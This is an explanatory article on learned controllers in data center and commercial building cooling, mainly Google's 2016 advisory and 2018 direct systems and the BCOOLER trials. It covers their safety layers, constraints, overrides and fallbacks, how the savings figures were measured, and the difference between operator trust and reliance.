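# What learned controllers in cooling, fusion and insulin dosing reveal about operator trust

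## Learned controllers, safety layers and what operator trust means

A learned controller is a control system whose decisions depend on a model or policy that engineers fitted to data, rather than on rules they wrote by hand. Over the past decade, companies and laboratories have used learned controllers to run data center cooling plants, heating and cooling in ordinary buildings, the magnets of tokamaks (doughnut-shaped fusion machines that confine hot plasma with magnetic fields), and insulin pumps for people with diabetes. The operator is the person or team responsible for the system, such as a facility engineer, a tokamak control team or the person wearing the pump, and can usually take back control.

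### From a thermostat-like loop to a learned policy

A chiller is a refrigeration machine that makes cold water for a large building. If engineers want the water to leave it at 44°F (about 7°C), that temperature is the setpoint. A sensor measures the temperature of the water leaving the chiller, and a controller compares the reading with the setpoint and adjusts the compressor to shrink the difference. Moments later the sensor measures the effect of that adjustment, and the cycle repeats. This feedback loop can therefore correct for events that nobody programmed into it, such as a crowd arriving in the lobby.

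The standard rule for the adjustment is PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative. If the water leaves at 46°F, the error is two degrees, and the controller computes

output = Kp × (present error) + Ki × (accumulated error) + Kd × (rate of change of the error).

The proportional term makes a larger correction the further the water is from its setpoint. On its own, it tends to leave the water short of the setpoint, because the correction shrinks with the error while a hot building needs steady cooling. The accumulated term supplies that steady correction because it keeps growing as long as any error remains. The rate term reduces the correction when the water is approaching the setpoint quickly, which limits overshoot. The formula makes no forecast, and an engineer picks its three gains, Kp, Ki and Kd.

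Model predictive control (MPC) looks ahead. At each step, the controller uses current measurements, a forecast and a model of the plant to find the best sequence of actions over a limited horizon. It applies only the first action, then solves the problem again at the next step with fresh measurements. The optimization includes limits on temperatures or flows. *Ten questions concerning reinforcement learning for building energy management* (Nagy, Henze and colleagues, 2023) points out that the controller can still breach these limits in practice, because the model never quite matches the building. MPC counts as a learned controller when its model comes from data, but not when an engineer derives the model from physics alone.

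Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy, meaning a rule that maps sensor readings to an action. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. The reward for a cooling plant can be simple. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), it was the negative of the energy the plant consumed in each five-minute step. The trained policy takes little compute to run, but training it takes a lot of data. Nagy and colleagues estimate that calibrating an MPC model takes days to weeks of building data, while learning an RL policy often takes years of data. Basic RL also has no way to specify a hard limit. A designer can penalize overheating, but *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller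 and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard RL does not by itself guarantee that a policy respects constraints. Most of the methods described below exist to address this limitation.

### Supervisory and direct control

A learned controller can work at two levels. Under supervisory control, it chooses setpoints and leaves the existing loops to reach them. Under direct control, it sets a valve position, coil voltage or pump rate itself. A poor setpoint wastes energy or warms a building over minutes or hours, while the chiller's own loop keeps running the machine. But no lower loop limits the effect of a poor coil voltage, so the only protection is whatever checks the engineers have added.

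A supervisory controller can do more than choose setpoints. Most of the twelve outputs of the one Luo and colleagues built were ordinary setpoints, but it also decided how many chillers, towers and pumps to run. Nagy and colleagues think RL in buildings belongs at the supervisory level. They think it is useful where planning hours ahead is useful, and see little point in having an algorithm relearn reactive rules that experts spent years refining. They cite a simulation study in which such rules matched both optimization-based and RL controllers when energy use was the only objective.

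"Direct control" can also mean that a controller acts without waiting for a person to carry out its recommendations, which causes some confusion. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that acted on the cooling in Google's data centers in this way, replacing a 2016 system that gave staff recommendations. A controller that only chooses setpoints can be direct in this sense.

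### Training a policy for a plant nobody can risk

RL learns by trial and error, but errors are unacceptable when controlling a hospital's cooling or a person's blood sugar. Engineers address this in three ways, which they often combine.

Engineers can train the policy in a simulator, where bad decisions use up only computing time, but the policy then inherits the simulator's errors. One remedy is to vary the simulator's parameters at random during training (domain randomization), so that the policy works across a range of possible plants. Schoellig and colleagues warn that this robustness reduces performance somewhat, and that it is hard to predict by how much. RL also appeals to building engineers partly because it needs no detailed model of each building, but an accurate simulator is such a model, so training in one gives up that saving.

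They can train from old logs, which is called offline RL. The algorithm learns from a fixed record of past states, actions and results, and never tries actions itself. The main difficulty is distribution shift. The new policy may favor actions that the record barely contains, and its estimates for those actions are little better than guesses. Luo and colleagues encountered a form of this problem. Their logs came from a rule-based controller that made many of the same choices throughout, so a neural network trained on them could predict well while ignoring the actions altogether. Such a network was useless for choosing between actions, but ordinary error scores did not reveal this, so the team had to write separate tests of how the predictions responded when an action changed.

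Or they can let the policy learn cautiously on the plant. In the same project, about 5% of the decisions were deliberate experiments, chosen from actions the software had already checked against the limits. For the rest, the software favored actions for which ten separately trained networks gave similar outputs, since differing outputs were treated as a sign of sparse data. The team retrained the networks every day. Learning this way is slow, because a plant that reports every five minutes yields around 300 data points a day, and operators can't see how the policy behaves in every season until the building has been through them all.

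How much of the controller comes out of such training varies a great deal from field to field:

- In data center cooling, and in the commercial buildings of Luo and colleagues, neural networks predict energy use and the outcomes that have limits, and a search over possible actions picks the best one.
- Trials in other buildings run from RL policies to MPC with a model fitted to the building.
- In tokamak experiments a neural network can be the whole policy, from magnetic measurements to coil commands.
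- Insulin systems mostly use a control law that engineers designed by hand, with a few parameters that the software re-estimates from the wearer's recent data.

The insulin designs are close to adaptive control, which *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes as adjusting a controller's parameters during operation when the form of the uncertainty is already known. A person who switches off such a pump is not judging neural networks, so it would be a mistake to pool that decision with a tokamak team's decision about a different technology.

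### The layers between policy and equipment

A safety layer is any check outside the learned policy that can block, alter or replace its action. A well-protected plant has several, applied in roughly the following order.

The first safety limits are on the controller's actions. In one building that Luo and colleagues studied, a chiller's water setpoint had to stay between 40°F and 52°F. Software can enforce a limit like this with certainty because it can check the proposed setpoint before sending it.

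Limits on outcomes are harder, because they concern what the plant will do next. "The supply water must stay at or below 45°F for the coming quarter of an hour" is a condition on the future, and the weather has a say in it. The method of Luo and colleagues was to predict the outcome for every candidate action and discard the candidate if

predicted value + α × (spread among the networks) > limit.

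The margin widened as the networks disagreed more. This layer depends on correct predictions to enforce the limits.

Schoellig and colleagues stress that a state can satisfy every constraint and still lead unavoidably to a violation. For example, to protect the chillers from constant cycling, the building controller could not switch them on and off more than once every two hours. Switching one off at noon may break no rule at the time but leave the building short of cooling at one o'clock, with no permitted way to restore it. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) proposes a filter that checks for this problem before a learned action is applied. The filter searches for a backup path, which is a sequence of later actions that would keep the plant within its limits and bring it to a set of states already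 known to be safe. It passes the action unchanged if such a path exists and otherwise substitutes the closest action that has one. The guarantee is mathematical, but it holds only if the assumptions about the plant are correct.

Guarantees also vary in strength. Brunke and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which must hold at every step, from probabilistic constraints, which must hold with at least a stated probability, and soft constraints, which the controller can violate at a penalty. An operator told that a controller "respects the temperature limit" would do well to ask which kind the vendor means.

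The next layer is the local controller, the on-site computer that ran the equipment before anyone added learning. In a building, it is part of the building management system. It runs its own checks and may change a command before passing it on. MediaPost's *Google Lets AI Run Data Cooling System For Search, Gmail, YouTube* reported that Google's cloud software vetted each action against the data center operators' list of safety constraints, and the local control system then checked the instruction against its own list. The repetition is deliberate, because a fault in the cloud software may not be present in the local software.

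Hardware interlocks sit below all the software. They are switches and relays that stop a machine when, for example, refrigerant pressure climbs too high or water stops flowing. They act the same way whoever or whatever issued the command, and they involve no prediction or optimization. They protect the machine but not necessarily the people who depend on its output, since a chiller that has tripped no longer cools anything.

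For that reason there has to be a fallback, a conventional controller that takes over when the learned one fails or is switched off. In a chiller plant, this is typically the old rule-based sequence of operations. Unlike a filter, which corrects a single action and leaves the learned controller in charge, the fallback takes over control entirely. It also needs upkeep, because it will work poorly if nobody has tuned its rules since the learned controller was installed.

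The last layer is the override, a person's power to replace the controller's action or switch the controller off. In an automatic exit, a rule triggers the handover to the fallback or to a human. In the buildings Luo and colleagues studied, the learned controller handed over automatically if it broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, or if it failed to produce an action, which could happen when the constraints contradicted one another.

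### Trust, and why reliance is easier to see

Research on automation distinguishes trust from reliance, although in everyday speech an operator who leaves a controller running is said to trust it. *Trust in automation*, a widely used 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that an agent, which may be a machine, will help someone reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is behavior, in this case whether the operator leaves the controller in charge.

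Trust and reliance often move together, but not always. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, observe that a person may also have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. A night-shift technician looking after forty air handlers with no one to help could easily be in that position. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study of students, participants trusted human experts more but relied more on AI systems, largely because approaching an expert had social downsides. Because the participants were students, not plant operators, the study is better evidence that trust and reliance can diverge than of how often they do among operators.

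Reliance is easier to measure than trust because it leaves a record. A control system can log which controller was in charge at every minute, and an insulin pump can store the hours it spent in automatic mode. To learn about trust, someone has to ask, and the answer may depend on whether an alarm went off the night before. Researchers therefore often use reliance as the measure of trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes this practice but distinguishes reliance, which is an observable behavior, from trust, which is a belief.

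The shortcut goes wrong for plants in at least two ways. First, the learned controller may have been off for an hour because of an automatic exit rather than an operator's decision, and a log that doesn't separate the two will make operators look more distrustful than they are. Second, reliance comes in degrees, as Lee and See acknowledge, although they treat it as on or off for simplicity. An operator can keep a controller running but narrow its range, or use staged release, handing over more equipment or wider limits as results come in. More reliance is also not always better. Raees and Papangelis use the word "appropriate" only for people who follow a system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

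Operators' attitudes are mostly hard to observe, but people who run plants tend to write down the arrangements around the controller. It therefore makes sense to start with four questions about those arrangements.

1. What may the controller change? A temperature setpoint within a band of twelve degrees is a much smaller grant of power than a dose of insulin or the voltage on a magnet.
2. Who sets its limits? It may be the operator, the vendor, a regulator or the research team, and an operator who can tighten the limits has an alternative to switching the controller off.
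3. Who can remove it? The list may include people on site, engineers at another company, and rules that act on their own.
4. Who must act to restore it? In the commercial buildings, either the developers or the building-system provider could disable the learned controller by hand, but afterwards it stayed off until the provider flipped a switch. Where the return takes a deliberate act and the exit does not, a controller can spend a long time off without anyone having decided against it.

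## Google's data centers: from advice to direct control of cooling

In 2014, Google began using machine learning to make its data centers more efficient. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, helped the data center team build a system that recommended cooling settings to staff. In 2018, Google let a later system control the cooling plant directly, partly because the staff had asked for that.

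### Advice that operators had to carry out

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how the advisory system worked. The team trained a group of neural networks on records from thousands of sensors, such as temperatures, pump speeds and setpoints, to predict the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE). PUE is the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.0 would mean all the energy went to computing, and anything above that is overhead, such as cooling and losses in power distribution. Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the team could check whether a recommendation would push the site past its operating limits.

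The software had no access to the equipment. Operators vetted each recommendation and then made the change by hand, which seems a cautious way to introduce a learned controller. Gamble and Gao report that the advice taught operators some better practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But operators also told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

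So the push for automation came at least partly from the people who would have to deal with a failure. They complained about the labor of following the system's advice, which they could have avoided by ignoring the advice if they had thought it was bad. Joe Kava, Google's vice president of data centers, said in 2018 that managers trusted the earlier system and had few concerns about giving an AI more control. But Kava and the developers both had reasons to describe the handover as smooth, and neither reported how many operators wanted it.

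### One five-minute cycle

Gamble and Gao announced the direct controller in August 2018, when it was already running in what they called "multiple" data centers. Cooling Post's *Google puts cooling under AI control* put Google's total at the time at 15 sites. The controller repeated the same steps every five minutes:

1. Software in the cloud takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
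2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature.
3. The software estimates its confidence in each possible action, of which there are billions, and drops those with low confidence.
4. From the rest, it looks for the actions with the lowest predicted energy use that also satisfy a list of safety constraints, which the data center's operators defined.
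5. The software sends the chosen actions to the data center, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints.
6. If they pass, the local system carries them out.

Gamble and Gao don't list the settings that the controller could change. In 2018 a different Google team, Lazic, Lu and colleagues, wrote in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* that DeepMind's earlier work had improved PUE by adjusting the temperature of the water leaving the cooling tower and the setpoints for injecting chilled water. If the direct controller did the same, it was supervisory control, with the existing loops still running the machines. Luo and colleagues, who later adapted the method to commercial buildings, write that their agent had to coordinate multiple chillers, which Google's did not, and that cooling demand in a Google data center is relatively stable. Both differences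 made the data center an easier place to start.

The move to direct control changed the operators' job more than it changed the software. Instead of judging each recommended action as it came up, as they had with the 2016 system, operators wrote the limits in advance and could take back control of the plant if they disliked what they saw.

### Eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms that took the place of a person approving each step.

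| Mechanism | When it acts |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation, so that only high-confidence actions go ahead | Before an action |
| Two-layer verification, in the cloud and at the site | Before an action |
| Constant communication between the cloud software and the plant | Throughout |
| Continuous monitoring for violations of the safety constraints | Throughout |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state if the AI controller violates a constraint | After a violation |
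| Smooth transfer during a failover, to prevent sudden changes | During the handover |
| Rules and heuristics as a backup | After AI control ends |
| Human override, which supersedes any AI action | At any time |

Half of the list is about leaving AI control rather than improving the AI's choices. That makes sense for a plant that already had a working controller. The on-site rules had cooled the servers before, so going back to them would use some extra energy but was unlikely to cause an outage. The smooth transfer matters because the learned controller and the old rules may use quite different settings, and jumping from one to the other might start or stop several large machines at once.

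The descriptions are short and omit details that an operator elsewhere would want before copying the design. Gamble and Gao don't define the neutral state or explain what the plant does if it loses contact with the cloud. They say that operators set the operating boundaries and can leave AI control at any time, but not who has to act to restore it. They also don't report how often operators or automatic rules ended AI control, which would be the best evidence of reliance.

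During a tornado watch that summer, the AI changed the settings of a cooling plant in the Midwest in a way that its operators found counterintuitive, according to Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018). On closer scrutiny, the change was the right one for saving energy in those conditions. With the advisory system, a puzzled operator could have ignored the recommendation, but here the operators scrutinized the change after the AI had already made it. This is only one anecdote, and Google had less reason to publicize cases where the operators' first reaction was correct.

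### Why Google kept the limits narrow

Gamble and Gao write that they confined the controller to a narrower operating range because they put safety and reliability ahead of energy savings. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured, which is a form of staged release.

The likely reason is distribution shift, as the networks' predictions would be least reliable for settings that were rare in the plant's records. A narrow range keeps the controller away from those settings, but some of them might have saved the most energy. Gamble and Gao acknowledge this trade-off but don't estimate how much more energy a wider range might have saved.

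Even within those limits, the controller found things that surprised the staff. Dan Fuenffinger, a data center operator who worked closely with it, said it learned to use winter weather to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does," he said. He is the only operator Gamble and Gao quote, and probably not a typical one. Lazic and colleagues thank a Daniel Fuenffinger, presumably the same person, for help with their own experiment.

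### What the savings figures measure

The 2016 figure is a 40% reduction in the energy used for cooling. Evans and Gao tested their system at one live data center and published a graph of what they called a typical day. PUE fell sharply when they turned the recommendations on and rose sharply when they turned them off. This is decent evidence that the recommendations caused the drop, because the weather doesn't usually change at those same moments. It is much weaker evidence about the saving over a whole year. Evans and Gao don't report how many days they tested or how they accounted for weather and computing load, and they describe the saving as "up to" 40% in one place and as consistently 40% in another.

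They also report that this came to a 15% reduction in PUE overhead. Suppose a building uses 12 units of energy on overhead for every 100 that its computers use, for a PUE of 1.12. Cutting the overhead by 15% saves 1.8 units, or about 1.6% of the building's total. Data Centre Magazine (2026) instead described a 15% improvement in PUE itself. In this example, that would mean a PUE of 0.95, which is impossible because a building can't use less energy than the computers inside it. The magazine also attributed the 40% saving to Google's whole global fleet, but Evans and Gao had described a test at one site and a plan to expand.

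The 2018 figure has a different baseline. Gamble and Gao report that the direct controller's improvement grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. They measured it in kW/ton, the electrical power the plant needs per ton of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kW of heat removal), and compared it with the plants' historical performance before AI control. The difference between this 30% and the 40% figure therefore doesn't measure how much efficiency was lost to narrower limits.

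Before-and-after comparisons like this one can pick up changes in weather, equipment or load. Gamble and Gao don't say whether the historical baseline includes the period when operators were following the 2016 advice, so it isn't clear how much direct control improved on that advice. They attribute the growth to more data, and their graph plots performance alongside the number of training examples, which rose from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. But the performance line is a trailing twelve-month figure, and the controller had been running for less than a year. If the window included months before the launch, some of the apparent improvement came from those months dropping out. The controller may well have improved with experience, but the graph doesn't show by how much.

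### The dispute over the 40% claim

Evans and Gao promised to explain their method in an upcoming publication. Two years later, Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2 AI to Control Googles Data Center Cooling* (2018) noted that much of Google's data was still unpublished. Since then, outsiders have had little published data to check.

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) says that the 40% claim drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility, but wrongly cites Lazic and colleagues as the critics. Lazic and colleagues mention DeepMind's work only briefly, as a successful demonstration of something complementary to their own, and don't criticize it. The criticism is still fair, because outsiders can't reproduce a result from a company blog post about one unnamed site without the data or the test protocol.

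Much of the field has the same problem. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, reviewed 63 papers and found that 18 of the 28 control studies tested their methods only in simulation, while five tested them on physical hardware or in a production facility. They coded the papers from abstracts, with no second coder, so the counts are approximate. They also point out that shared benchmarks appeared only in 2024 and 2025, so researchers spent the previous decade testing controllers on private setups. They add that nobody has published a retest of the headline results on the shared benchmarks.

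Google's large saving is still believable for one site, especially given the on-off graph, but it is unreliable as a forecast for other operators. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls the 2016 result the industry's best-known benchmark, and warns that savings figures for AI cooling are not always comparable and may be of little use for estimating what operators could save at their own facilities.

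### Was it reinforcement learning?

News coverage in 2018 often called the direct controller reinforcement learning (RL). ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI*, for example, said it worked by trial and error, like DeepMind's Go-playing program. Gamble and Gao never use the term. Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026) counts the building controller of Luo and colleagues as a field case of RL, but does not count Google's data centers because no public primary source establishes that the controller used RL rather than predictive control.

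The paper by Luo and colleagues comes close to being that source. Most of them worked at DeepMind or Google, and they write that their core RL algorithm is "similar to the one used" for the data centers. Their method counts as RL because they retrain the controller daily, using the results of its own decisions to evaluate and improve its policy.

The 2018 announcement fits that description, but it also fits predictive control with a learned model. In both cases, networks predict the results of possible actions and a search picks one. Telling them apart would require knowing exactly what Google trained its networks to predict and whether it used the controller's own experience to improve the policy. The word "similar" makes RL more likely, but not certain.

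In practice, operators need to know whether the controller experiments on the plant. Luo and colleagues built in occasional experiments, but Gamble and Gao describe only the opposite, a filter that removes low-confidence actions. "Trial and error" therefore misleadingly describes what Google told its operators to expect.

### A separate experiment on a server floor

Lazic and colleagues give far more detail about their controller, which Google tested inside a large data center. DeepMind's system controlled the plant that makes cold water, while theirs controlled the dozens of air handling units on the server floor that use such water to cool the air. This was direct control in the stricter sense, because the controller set each unit's fan speed and water valve itself instead of leaving the valve position to a lower control loop.

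Each unit already had its own hand-tuned PID controller. Because these controllers acted independently, some units could end up doing little while others ran at full capacity, and Google used an extra layer of software to rebalance them. Lazic and colleagues replaced this arrangement with MPC, using one model for the whole floor:

x[t] = A₁x[t−1] + … + A₅x[t−5] + B₁u[t−1] + … + B₅u[t−5] + C d[t−1]

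Here x holds the temperatures and air pressures, u the fan speeds and valve positions, and d the things the controller can't change, such as server load and the temperature of the incoming water. Each step lasts 30 seconds. The model is linear, with no neural network, and the software learns the matrices A, B and C. The controller minimizes a penalty on both distance from the setpoints and the use of fans and water.

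The software learned the matrices by moving the fans and valves at random for about three hours while the servers were running. To limit the risk, it kept every control within a range that historical data indicated was safe and moved no control by more than a set amount in one step. In NIPS's published reviews of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), one reviewer asked whether the limits on the controls were the only protection or whether the team was also monitoring temperatures at critical points. The paper describes the sensors but no override or fallback, so it documents the control method better than it documents how the floor's operators supervised it.

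The model trained on the random movements controlled cooling at the lowest cost. Lazic and colleagues trained a second model on a week of logs from the PID controllers, which was 56 times as much data, and a third on three hours of data without deliberate exploration. They ran the floor with each model for about a day. In periods when temperature and pressure were close to target, the average cost was 110.2 with the first model, 117.9 with the second and 140.4 with the third. Like the rule-based logs from the commercial buildings, the PID logs varied too little for a model to learn what each action did.

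The team then compared one day of the new controller with a week of PID control, using the same kind of temperature setpoint. The new controller's average cost was 116.7, against 142.2 for PID. Its advantage was largest with warm incoming water and a high server load. With cool water and a low load, PID had the lower cost, at 95.3 against 106.4.

Jadhav and Liu present this as a "rigorously documented" 17.9% cost reduction. The arithmetic is right, but the figure measures the controller's own objective, which Lazic and colleagues caution doesn't exactly match the dollar cost. In dollars, the new controller cost 6% less than PID with the same kind of setpoint, and about 9% less when it directly regulated the air in front of the servers. They describe the 9% as a potential saving in server-floor cooling costs that needs longer experiments to measure precisely. This saving is smaller than the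 one DeepMind reported and applies to a different part of the cooling system, and Lazic and colleagues show how they calculated it.

### What Google has said since

Google has said little about the 2018 controller in its recent public statements. *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives a fleet-wide average PUE of 1.09 for 2025 and credits investments across Google's AI infrastructure, from chip design to model deployment, without mentioning AI control of cooling. The published highlights of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) don't mention it either. They credit hardware, software and clean energy purchases for lower emissions in Google's own operations, and the only AI products they list are for customers, such as Nest thermostats and fuel-efficient routes in Maps.

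Google may still be using the controller, since companies tend to stop announcing a tool once it becomes routine. The low PUE doesn't show whether it is, because better buildings and equipment could produce that figure without learned control.

The plants have also been changing. Google Cloud's *Agile AI architectures* (2025) describes cooling redesigned for AI, including a liquid cooling system called Project Deschutes, and discusses the "spikiness" of AI training workloads. A controller that learned from older plants with steady demand would need new data for such a site, and operators would have reason to start again with narrow limits on its control.

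## Two commercial buildings: how an RL agent was given control and removed from it

Google built the controller for its own data centers, owned the cooling plants and employed the people who ran them. Its next cooling project split those roles. DeepMind and Google supplied a reinforcement learning (RL) agent called BCOOLER, and Trane Technologies supplied the building management systems that carried out its decisions. The trials took place at two cooling plants, one serving several buildings on a university campus and the other a mixed-use building with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Luo and colleagues, who ran the trials, explain how the agent gained and lost control in more detail than Google did for its data centers.

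### How BCOOLER chose its settings

Every five minutes, BCOOLER had about a minute to produce a full set of plant settings. Hand-written rules, rather than a neural network, first chose how many chillers to run. Because there was a limit on how often chillers could cycle, this choice required a forecast two hours ahead, while the other settings needed one of only 5 to 15 minutes. The team also left out the order in which chillers take turns, which the plant can change only every few weeks, so the learned part of BCOOLER never made the choices that were slowest to undo.

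For the remaining settings, the software generated candidates, each a complete combination of temperatures, flows, pressures, and pump and tower counts. Even four values for each continuous setting would give about 10 million combinations. The software went through the settings one at a time and dropped values that broke a limit before moving on, which left about 100,000 candidates. Most of the values it tried were close to the current ones, to allow fine adjustments, and a few were further away.

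Ten neural networks then evaluated every candidate. They had the same design but started from different random weights and received the training data in different orders. Each network predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. For each of the 24 limits on sensor readings, it also predicted the highest reading in that window, or the lowest if the limit was a minimum. The peak matters because water that averages 44°F over 15 minutes may still exceed 45°F for part of that time.

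The software then rejected any candidate whose average prediction came too close to a limit. In these trials, the margin was set to one standard deviation of the networks' predictions. BCOOLER usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar penalty for disagreement among the networks about energy. About 14 decisions on a full day, or 5%, were deliberate experiments. For these, it treated disagreement about energy as a bonus and picked at random, with better-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen.

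### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F for the next 15 minutes. Two candidates have the same average prediction, but the networks' individual predictions are much closer together for one of them. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted peak | 44.4°F | 44.4°F |
| Spread among the ten networks | 0.3°F | 0.9°F |
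| Prediction plus spread | 44.7°F | 45.3°F |
| Predicted power | 320 kW | 300 kW |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

Candidate A uses settings the plant has often run at. Candidate B slows a pump to a speed that is rare in the records, so the networks have few examples to learn from. BCOOLER would reject B and give up the predicted 20 kW saving. With α at 3, it would reject A too, because 44.4 + 3 × 0.3 is 45.3. The choice of α therefore determines how much extra energy the plant uses for the sake of caution.

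### Where the safety margin can fail

A small spread shows that the networks agree, but they may all share an error. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) warn of this problem in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, which covers engineering simulations, including airflow over cars. In their car test, ranges based on the spread of five networks should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but did so only 68% of the time, even for the body style in the training data. For an unfamiliar body style with a very different rear end, the error in predicted pressure was about 35% larger, but the spread was only 11% larger.

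Those percentages don't apply to chiller plants, but BCOOLER's networks could share errors in the same way. Tangsali and colleagues largely corrected the 68% figure by rescaling the spread against separate data, a step that Luo and colleagues don't describe.

Even an accurate spread gives limited protection when α is 1. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve, a candidate that only just passes has about a one-in-six chance of breaking the limit. Candidates that use little energy will often be close to a limit, since warmer supply water usually takes less energy to make.

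A margin like this was acceptable because the managers permitted small violations. The team considered penalizing BCOOLER for each violation instead, but found it very hard to get anyone to say how large the penalty should be.

### Turning the managers' judgment into 83 constraints

BCOOLER had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. The team compiled the list with Trane and the facility managers before the trials. The managers could easily tell whether something was wrong in a particular situation, but they had never had to list in advance everything that could go wrong, in a form that software could check.

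Some constraints were complicated even after someone had identified them. One limit on a temperature t₁ was

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) × (o₁ − l₂)))).

Luo and colleagues say only that the other symbols are a mix of measurements and values that the facility manager chose, but the formula looks like a sliding limit. Suppose o₁ is the outdoor temperature, and the manager wants 50°F water when it is 60°F outside and 44°F water when it is 80°F outside. At 70°F outside, the target is halfway between, or 47°F. The formula allows three degrees above that, so the limit is 50°F unless the fixed maximum, h₃, is lower. A manager could explain this rule in a sentence or two, but might never have thought of it as a formula.

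The constraints also interacted, and sometimes they left BCOOLER no legal action. In a hypothetical case, a setpoint can move by at most one degree per step, and a manager lowers the maximum setpoint from 50°F to 45°F while the chiller is set to 48°F. BCOOLER can then go no lower than 47°F, which is still above the new maximum. When conflicts like this came up in the trials, the team had to work out with Trane and the managers which constraints the plant really needed.

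The team found other mistakes by comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old rule-based controller. Several times, the old controller took an action that BCOOLER would also have taken if its constraints had allowed it. Some limits on sensor readings were so tight that both controllers broke them. The written constraints were evidently stricter than the plants' normal practice, and the team worked with Trane to relax them.

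This makes a simple count of violations misleading. A manager who saw BCOOLER exceed a limit would also need to know how often the old controller exceeded it. Luo and colleagues published this comparison for one trial, in which the two controllers satisfied the limits at similar rates.

*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review, lists advisory interfaces to RL and model predictive control among the roles language models could take on in trials with a person in the loop. Such an interface might eventually draft the formula above from a manager's description, but an engineer would still have to check that it matched what the manager meant.

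### A 47°F setpoint under a 45°F limit

One of BCOOLER's better decisions would have looked like a mistake to an operator. The supply water had to stay at or below 45°F, as measured by a master sensor. Each chiller used its own sensor to reach its setpoint, and one chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the master sensor. When that chiller was set to 45°F, the master sensor read 43°F, so the water was colder than necessary. BCOOLER learned this difference from the data and set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the master reading to 45°F.

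An operator looking at the chiller would have seen a setpoint of 47°F and, soon afterwards, a water temperature of 47°F, both of which seemed to break the limit. To see that they didn't, the operator would have had to know that the limit applied at the master sensor and check the reading there. A short note saying that the chiller's sensor read two degrees higher than the master sensor would have prevented the confusion, but Luo and colleagues don't describe any display that explained BCOOLER's choices. They discovered the behavior by analyzing its decisions, and they don't say whether anyone at the site objected to it.

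The operator could reasonably have asked how anyone knew that the master sensor was the accurate one. BCOOLER's data showed that the two sensors disagreed, but not which was right. If the master sensor was reading two degrees too low, the water was at 47°F, and BCOOLER was violating the limit even though the master sensor's reading satisfied it.

Fixing the chiller's sensor could also have caused trouble. Sensors at these plants drifted, and recalibrating them made their readings jump. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor to match the master, a 47°F setpoint would produce 47°F water by both measures. All ten networks would have learned the old relationship, so they might make nearly the same wrong prediction, and the safety margin would be small. The plant would then depend on the rule that removed BCOOLER after a large violation, or on the technician telling the developers about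 the repair.

BCOOLER also often ran the cooling towers harder than the old rules did, to make colder condenser water, which carries heat away from the chillers. The towers used more power, but the chillers used less, and the plant's total went down. An operator watching only the towers would have seen their power use rise for no obvious reason and could have thought it wasteful.

### The tests that decided whether to deploy a model

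Ordinary accuracy scores had not revealed that some networks were ignoring the actions, so the team created a set of "model unit tests", named after the small automatic checks that programmers run on pieces of code.

Each test started with a relationship that experts already understood, such as the fact that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy. The team checked this against past data from similar weather. At a load of about 200 tons, two chillers used more power than one, while at 800 tons they used less. The team could then take a recorded moment with two chillers running, change the number to one in the model's input, and leave everything else the same. If the predicted energy use changed by about the expected amount, the model had learned the relationship. Early models' predictions didn't change at all. In another test, the team took a moment when the chillers were set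 to 42°F and moved the setpoint up or down by half a degree.

The team eventually had a few dozen relationships and too many tests to inspect one by one. It combined the test results into a single score, based on the average gap between the predicted and expected changes, and this score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. The team was willing to accept larger ordinary prediction errors from some modifications that improved the score.

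The team cut the number of sensor inputs from 176 to 50 and let each group of predictions use only the relevant ones, which significantly improved the networks' performance on the tests. But the model still hadn't learned how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use, which mattered because those pumps use a lot of power. One solution was to train only on data from BCOOLER's own time in control and ignore the old controller's logs, even though they contained about ten times as much data.

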